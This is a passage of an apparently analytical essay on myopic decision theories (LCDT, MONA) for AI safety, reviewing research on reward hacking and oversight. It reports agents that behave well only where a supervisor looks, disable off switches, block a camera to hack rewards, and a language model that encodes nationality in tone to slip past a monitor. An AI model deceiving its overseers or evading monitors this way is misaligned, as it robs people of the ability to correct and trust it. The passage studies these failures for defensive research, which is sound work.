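The protection against deliberate replacement also depends on how the agent's graph describes the agent itself. One commenter imagined an agent that believes it can never influence its future self, but also believes that changing a few logic gates in a certain processor would make things it wants happen. If the adviser's graph represents its later self as gates, with none marked as a decision, LCDT cuts nothing. Rewriting then scores 19.9 more than doing nothing, so the adviser does it. The same commenter suggested that an imperfect LCDT agent might learn from records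 that people usually do Y after agents like itself do X, and count this in favour of X. Shimi agreed that the agent would learn this relation, but said that a true LCDT agent would cut it when deciding.

### A bet the adviser is sure to lose

By a traditional test, an agent's probabilities are inconsistent if someone could sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The adviser fails this test even though both of its models describe possible worlds.

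Suppose the adviser's designers have fixed its prior over its own action at "plain report". In its planning model, the reader then approves with probability 0.5 whichever report it sends. Today's flattering report is well researched and has a quality of 4, so it scores 4 + 5 = 9, while the plain one scores 8. The adviser therefore sends the flattering report. A machine trades tickets that pay their holder 1 if the reader approves.

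1. As part of the decision to send the report, the adviser may sell a ticket for 0.6. In its planning model the ticket will cost it 0.5 on average, so selling scores an extra 0.1, and it sells.
2. Before the reader has reached a verdict, the machine offers the adviser an identical ticket for 0.8. The report is now in the past and buying a ticket has no effect on the reader, so LCDT cuts nothing between the report and the verdict. The adviser now gives approval its true probability of 0.9, values the ticket at 0.9, and buys it.

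The two tickets cancel out whatever the reader decides. The adviser has received 0.6 and paid 0.8, so it has lost 0.2 for certain, as its predictive model implied from the start.

The loss arises because the adviser uses a different planning model for each decision. It would disappear if the prior had correctly predicted that the adviser would flatter, since the ticket would then be worth 0.9 at both stages. But the loss doesn't depend on a false belief, because a path-specific agent with the plain report as its default would calculate with the true model and still make both trades.

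If an agent's planning model describes an impossible world, a single decision is enough to guarantee that it loses money. In the discussion, Collman described an agent that is 99% certain that a kite no longer exists and 80% certain that its owner is still flying it. If the agent can buy tickets in the same decision as burning the kite, it should be willing to pay 0.95 for a ticket that pays 1 if the kite is gone, and 0.75 for one that pays 1 if the owner is still flying it. The two tickets would cost 1.70 and at most one could pay out, so the agent would lose at least 0.70.

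These losses give a designer a good reason to keep such an agent away from anyone who might exploit it. But the agent can't prevent them itself, because to avoid the second trade it would have to influence its own later decision, which is impossible in its planning model.

### What training preserves

Training can change an agent's decision rule whether or not the agent would choose to change it. If developers reward the adviser for quality and approval, a version that takes its effect on readers into account will receive 2 more units of reward per report on average. Older and much simpler experiments show that whether training produces that version depends on the learning algorithm.

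Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action isn't always the one carried out, for instance because a supervisor overrides it. An agent that ignores the overrides is planning with a false model of its own influence. They compared four reinforcement-learning algorithms:

- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus what the agent could earn afterwards if it always took the best action.
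- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will next do whatever its current policy picks.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually took place.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent, as long as every action keeps being tried in every situation during training. Both algorithms credit each reward to the action that was carried out. When a supervisor replaces action A with action B, the algorithms learn about B but not about the consequences of choosing A. Orseau and Armstrong had already shown that Q-learning ignores temporary interruptions.

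In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task honestly is worth 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward is worth 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The last column follows from these payoffs.

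| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor's later interventions but not for a possible override at the current step, so it stays in the simulation. Evolution strategies find the policy that earns the most reward, which is to behave well wherever the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their behaviour reveals the flaw in the reward to the overseer. Hubinger hoped LCDT would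 have the same benefit.

Two further tests showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The algorithms that ignored interference from a supervisor also ignored damage they did to themselves, much as an LCDT agent is indifferent to every change in its decision rule, whoever makes it.

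These results count against the idea that experience always corrects a false model. In the main experiment, the supervisor repeatedly aborted the Q-learning agent's task over ten million steps, and the agent never adapted. The false assumption was part of the rule for learning from data, so no data could remove it. But the environments were tiny, and the experiments don't show that a false assumption would survive in a system that learns general methods of reasoning, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

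*Discovering Agents* (2022) considers the same kind of problem and points out that ignoring what one knows about the overrides is generally suboptimal. Any process that selects for reward, including selection by developers, will therefore tend to favour agents that take the overrides into account. Developers who compared these four algorithms by average reward alone would discard Q-learning and keep evolution strategies, the only one of the four that learned to deceive its supervisor.

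## Whether the optimisation moves somewhere else

The evolution strategies that learned to deceive their supervisor contained no planner, only a search that kept the policies with the highest rewards. An agent's behaviour can therefore look strategic even if nothing inside the agent weighs up consequences, because a search outside the agent selected that behaviour.

This makes precise lhc's suspicion that LCDT only pushes the consequentialism deeper. LCDT restricts only the step that scores acts, so an act can't score higher because of its effects on other people's decisions. But other processes supply the list of possible acts, the causal graph, and the marks on the decision nodes that this step uses. If one of those processes selects for effects on people, the whole system will tend to have those effects, even though the scoring step follows LCDT exactly.

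Suppose a separate program drafts the adviser's reports and discards any that readers would probably dislike. It gives the adviser two flattering drafts, one with a quality of 1 and one with a quality of 0.8. The adviser scores them at 1 + 10p and 0.8 + 10p, where p is its fixed probability of approval, and sends the first. Readers approve of it 90% of the time. The adviser chose on quality alone, but both drafts were flattering because the program had filtered out those that readers would probably dislike.

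An outsider can test for this. Suppose readers come to dislike flattery, and the whole system has time to learn about the change. If its reports become plainer, some part of it was probably selecting them for the readers' reactions. To find out which part, one needs narrower tests. lhc's commentary and the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggest four places to look:

- the process that learns the causal graph
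- a planner that the agent simulates, such as HCH
- the marks that distinguish agents from other things
- errors in the graph that happen to undo the cut.

### The process that learns the graph

lhc asked where an LCDT agent gets its model of HCH. If somebody hands it a finished model, the agent only has to copy the model's output, and the safety problem lies with whatever built the model. If the agent has to learn the model itself, it needs a reason to study, and LCDT takes that reason away.

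For example, suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 for giving the same answer as HCH and thinks two answers are equally likely. It can first run a calculation that would reveal HCH's answer, but doing so lowers its utility by 0.1. On its predictive model, calculating has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and guessing has 0.5. But the calculation only helps by changing the agent's later decision about what to answer. LCDT cuts the arrow to that decision, so in the planning model calculating only lowers utility by 0.1, and the agent guesses.

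The learning therefore has to come from something other than the agent's own decisions, most obviously gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network's numbers to improve its results in training. lhc pointed out that the argument for LCDT's myopia doesn't cover this process. Training that rewards only accurate forecasts doesn't particularly favour graphs that lead to manipulation, but training that rewards the results of the agent's acts will favour any graph that leads to high-reward acts, including manipulative ones.

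Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a gap of this kind between a short-sighted learner and the process around it. They built very simple environments where a learner can improve its later results by changing the situation it will face. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

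| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains 0.5 at the present step and loses 1 at the next, so an agent that always cooperates does better than one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight, which should make the agent defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Several agents train side by side, and at intervals the method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and varies their learning rates. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent's learning rule was as short-sighted as before and the rewards hadn't changed, but agents that happened to cooperate ended up with higher scores, so the outer loop copied them.

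The same thing happened in the other environment, where a learner forecasts two random numbers. Both average 0, so its best forecast is 0 for each. Forecasting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error on that number, but makes the first number exactly 0 next time, and so fully predictable. Ordinary learners made the best forecasts, while learners with the outer loop often didn't.

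A longer time horizon explains only some of this. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over several steps, cooperation disappeared once they reduced the number of steps to one, but population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. They hypothesise that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to be collecting higher rewards. Selection would then favour an act for what it indicates about the past, much as evidential decision theory does. In support, they found that Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, so a system can apparently act non-myopically even when no part of it optimises for future reward.

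The experiments show that a restriction on a learning rule doesn't constrain a process that selects among the learners. They don't show what an LCDT agent would do, because these learners had no causal graph and didn't plan. The restriction was also different. An LCDT agent that cared about later rewards would cooperate in this game, because its present move affects the next reward directly as well as through any later decision.

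Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that any investment would benefit another learner. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and single-step intervals. The same remedy failed in their simulated recommendation service. There, the outer loop caused extra changes in the users only when the recommenders were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system passing such a test is poor evidence about a stronger one.

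The corresponding test for LCDT would put the entire training process into a small environment where influencing a person is the only way to do better. The test would have to include developers who compare finished versions and keep the one with the best results, since that selection is also an outer loop.

### The simulated planner

In November 2021, Hubinger posted a plan for making AI safe with roughly the machine-learning methods of the time. The first step was to find a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people might want from a powerful AI but would never act deceptively. Later steps would check whether a model belonged to this class and keep it there during training. Hubinger expected checking to be the hardest part. In his reply, Yudkowsky compared the later steps to planning what to do after somebody has belled the cat, because he thought the hard part was finding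 the class at all.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that designs a molecular machine. The machine has to produce coordinated effects over hours and days, so the AI has to choose a design for its later effects. In his view, this work makes the system far-sighted, even though the computer's transistors contain no model of the future and its program looks like a myopic HCH.

Another commenter read this as a sort of conservation law, in which a system whose plans succeed in having specific, far-reaching effects must have reasoned about such effects. Yudkowsky endorsed that reading. Hubinger also agreed with the law but didn't think it counted against his proposal, since a simulator can follow HCH's far-sighted reasoning even if its only goal is to give HCH's answer.

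They therefore agreed that the reasoning has to happen somewhere, but disagreed about whether it brings far-sighted goals with it. The commenter who had proposed the conservation law thought it normally would, because imitating a person well requires an agent to organise its own thinking and plan ahead, and a system that does this is already close to one that schemes. Hubinger accepted that far-sighted goals might arise by default, but not that they had to. He was describing the kind of agent developers should aim for, and left how to train one to the later steps.

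Another commenter, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, objected that Hubinger had moved the danger into HCH. The imitation would either be too crude to do the useful work or reproduce the whole far-sighted process, including any deception. On this view, the extra layer is like extra gears in a perpetual-motion machine, which only make the impossible step harder to find. Hubinger replied that developers should therefore imitate something that doesn't deceive. They can't run HCH itself because it is far too inefficient.

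That reply concedes that the far-sightedness moves but denies that this is harmful. It is somewhat persuasive, because HCH consists of people. Developers can choose the person and read the questions and answers that the copies exchange, whereas they can't read the goals of an opaque optimiser. But the reply depends on accurate imitation. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have good enough copies of a person until many years after some other AI had ended the world, and he expected imperfect copies to become lethal when people used them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger considered this a legitimate objection to plain imitation, in which developers train a model until it behaves like the person, though it might have some other goal that happens to produce similar behaviour. He wanted a model whose actual goal was to match what the real person would do with that much help.

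Small errors matter in a process as large as HCH. If each copy gives the right answer 99% of the time, and a question needs 100 right answers in a row, the chance of getting them all is about 37%. If it needs 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%. Holtman worried that HCH's structure would amplify errors like this. Joe Collman was more hopeful, because uncertainty would build up instead of mistakes as long as the model of a person isn't overconfident about its own accuracy. Random errors are also more likely to spoil a plan than to turn it towards a new purpose. The optimisation could have moved only if the errors were biased in one direction, for instance because training had favoured answers that people liked.

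Hubinger thought that HCH probably wouldn't be capable enough. One of his suggestions was to have the agent output the hypothesis with the highest product of two scores, its prior plausibility according to HCH and its fit to the data. This could make the system more capable, but a search through hypotheses would then do some of the selecting that the simulated people previously did.

Shimi suggested that developers could look for problems by having a myopic simulator simulate different people or systems, including some they suspect of deception, and comparing the results. They could also put small questions to real people and check whether the simulated ones answer alike. A simulator with no goal of its own has no reason to interfere with these comparisons. If its answers keep differing from the real ones in the same direction, something other than the simulated person is influencing them.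 But a deceptive agent posing as a simulator could pass by answering the test questions honestly.

### Simulating an agent without creating one

Collman asked whether an LCDT agent could simulate HCH without creating other agents. Suppose a simulation gives the same output as a person for every input. If the person counts as an agent because of how she behaves, so does the simulation. A test that counts only the person as an agent would have to depend on something other than behaviour, and it might then miss other agents.

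If the simulation does contain agents, the LCDT agent can't manage it sensibly. Suppose it gets 1 for matching HCH and 0.01 for the computing time it saves by speeding up one part of the simulation, but speeding up that part reduces the chance of a match from 0.9 to 0.2. On the predictive model, leaving the part alone scores 0.9 and speeding it up scores 0.21. But if the part counts as an agent, the planning model removes the decision's influence on it. If the prior assumes the part is left alone, the planning model keeps the chance of a match at 0.9 and scores speeding it up at 0.91. The LCDT agent therefore speeds it up, and its simulation will probably fail to match HCH.

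Hubinger called this a real concern. He expected an LCDT agent to simulate HCH only by means that don't involve agents, which might be safer than running agents internally. But he acknowledged that there might be no efficient way to do this. He hoped for a better theory of how to break one decision into smaller computations, which he thought every causal decision theory needs anyway.

Collman saw two ways around his argument, and a difficulty with each. A simulation that copies a person only on a narrow range of questions might lack whatever makes the person an agent, but HCH is attractive because it can answer almost any question. Alternatively, the simulation might consist of many parts, none of which is an agent. But a person also consists of such parts, and LCDT isn't supposed to let an agent manipulate people by describing them as collections of molecules.

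He also distinguished between not trying to create agents and not creating them. An LCDT agent that improves its simulation might turn a useful component into an agent by accident. It wouldn't take care to avoid this, because it is hard for a system to be completely indifferent to its influence on agents and also try to prevent them from arising.

In practice, somebody or something else has to tune the simulation, which leads back to the training process. Shimi expected the result to be easier to understand than an ordinary neural network, since one would at least know which part of the causal graph represents the human. Collman replied that the graph might contain a single box labelled "HCH" with an opaque network inside it. LCDT doesn't forbid that. Developers would have to examine the box itself to find out whether it contains a planner, because a proof about the step that reads its output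 wouldn't show this.

### Deciding what counts as an agent

If an adviser models its reader as nerves and muscles, its causal graph has no decision node on the path to the reader's approval, so the adviser flatters. Training on its rewards can encourage it to model the reader this way, because it earns 2 more per report if its graph doesn't mark the reader as an agent. lhc considered a patch under which an agent may not influence anything that counts as an agent at any level of description, but then noticed that this would create pressure to find descriptions in which nothing counts as an agent.

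A definition of agents that didn't depend on the description would help. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, proposes that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions influenced the world differently. To make this precise, they give each variable in a causal graph a second variable for its mechanism, the rule that determines its value. An experimenter changes one mechanism and sees which others respond. An act is a decision if changing what it brings about changes the rule that produces it.

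Suppose a reader presses one button to approve a report and another to disapprove. An experimenter swaps the wires behind the buttons and tells the reader. A reader who cares about the verdict will now press the other button, so the press is a decision. But the light that carries the report to the reader's eye travels the same way however the buttons are wired. This test can therefore mark the press as a decision even if the adviser's graph replaces the reader with a chain of physical events, and LCDT then has an arrow to cut. It is less clear what the test would mark in a graph that listed millions of atoms and had no variable for the press.

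Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater would work, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one. Similarly, a trained policy that has stopped learning may not be an agent, although the training process that produced it is.

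If readers started to dislike flattery, an LCDT adviser would go on sending the plain report for the same reason as before, so it isn't an agent with respect to the reader's approval. But if a training process would have produced a different adviser for different readers, that process is an agent with respect to approval. lhc's phrase about pushing the consequentialism deeper is then literally correct, and Kenton and colleagues' test would locate it in the training process.

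The definition also supports Collman. Within the simulated world, a good simulation of a person will adapt as the person would if its input includes a change in what the buttons do. It won't respond to a change in what people really do with its output unless somebody includes that in its input. So whether the simulation is an agent depends partly on whether the experimenter changes the simulated world or the real one.

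Developers can check for bad marking more simply by giving the adviser two accurate graphs of the same reader, one showing the reader as a single node and the other as a chain of physical events. If the adviser sends different reports, its restraint depends on how the reader is described. Developers can also watch for marks that disappear from the graph during training while rewards go up.

### Errors that undo the cut

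lhc worried that a causal graph could become less and less accurate during training while the agent's results kept improving, because a mistake in the graph might make up for the restriction in the decision rule. The adviser shows how this could happen. Suppose its graph acquires a false arrow running directly from Report to the adviser's utility, as if flattery were worth an extra 4 by itself. The fixed probability of approval is 0.5.

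| Model | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 8 | 10 |
| Correct graph with the reader cut out | 8 | 6 |
| Faulty graph with the reader cut out | 8 | 10 |

The false arrow puts back exactly what the cut removed, so the adviser flatters the reader even though it follows LCDT and its graph marks the reader correctly. If developers train the adviser on the utility it actually receives, they will reward the version with the faulty graph.

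lhc's suggested remedy was to check the graph's accuracy or to reward it. Before the cut, the faulty graph predicts a utility of 14 for flattery, because it counts both the reader's reaction and the false bonus. The true average is 10, so training that penalises bad forecasts would tend to remove the error. This works only if the adviser uses the same graph to forecast and to plan. A neural network could learn one set of numbers for answering questions and another for choosing reports.

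Developers should therefore test its choices as well. If the adviser knows that nobody will read the report, the correct graph gives 3 for the plain report and 1 for the flattering one. The faulty graph gives 3 and 5, so the adviser chooses flattery even without a reader. A subtler error might apply the bonus for flattery only when there is a reader. Developers could catch that by retraining the adviser with readers who dislike flattery. If the bonus turns into a penalty, the false arrow has been representing the reader's reaction.

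### Training on one step at a time

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, is a more recent attempt to control where an agent's foresight comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give it credit only for

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take actions that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they are a good idea.

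MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one action to prepare for another and so gets a high reward in an unwanted way. They use a causal graph of the training objective to prove which variables an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. An ordinary agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one to control only the state its action leads to, its immediate reward and the approval.

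MONA and LCDT remove almost opposite influences. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on an overseer's decision but can plan for rewards a century away, whereas a MONA agent ignores later rewards but still has reason to impress the overseer now. If the reader's approval comes straight after the report, a MONA adviser scores the flattering report at 10 and the other at 8, so it flatters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent this kind of flattery. But under MONA the adviser would get no credit for rigging the records a month later, which LCDT permits.

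Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It got a reward for tests that were valid and correct, however little they covered, and another for code that passed them. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept back, and this held across ten runs of each method.

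In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, the rewarded decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

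The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to describe the same facts more or less favourably depending on where the applicant came from. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each form, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its performance. In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages, but not that the monitor caused them.

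The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earned a reward of 1, and the episode ended if the camera detected this. Ordinary agents blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, MONA training removed the habit, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

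A fourth environment, which Farquhar and colleagues report only in an appendix, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including coded bids, but never settled on one. MONA and ordinary training therefore led to the same behaviour, so the evidence for MONA comes from agents that coordinate with themselves.

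None of these agents plans with a model it knows to be false. MONA changes which results training rewards, so it is closer to a restriction on values than to LCDT. It also doesn't guarantee what goals the trained model will have. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, so training on short steps can produce behaviour that spans many steps. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue long-term tricks that its MONA training never encouraged, for example because of a character it acquired earlier. They cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a myopically trained system could learn to optimise internally.

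MONA loses performance in the way we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. If the approval comes from an ideal forecast, MONA finds the best possible policy, and if it comes from an expert's way of acting, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But it can't normally learn a brilliant strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks didn't yet justify the loss of performance. For more capable systems, developers would also need to make each step short enough that nothing unacceptable could happen within it.

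A MONA system moves foresight to the overseer, where people can examine it, but it doesn't always stay there. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual result of passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model. The agent under training couldn't influence the copy's rules and got credit for only one step. It still learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, because the copy responded to the tone and made more profitable decisions.

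A prediction market could cause the same problem without a simulation. If traders noticed that a summary gave away the applicant's nationality, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. The more closely an overseer's approval follows real results, the more reward the agent can earn and the more of the old incentive returns. If the overseer waits for the final result and bases approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.
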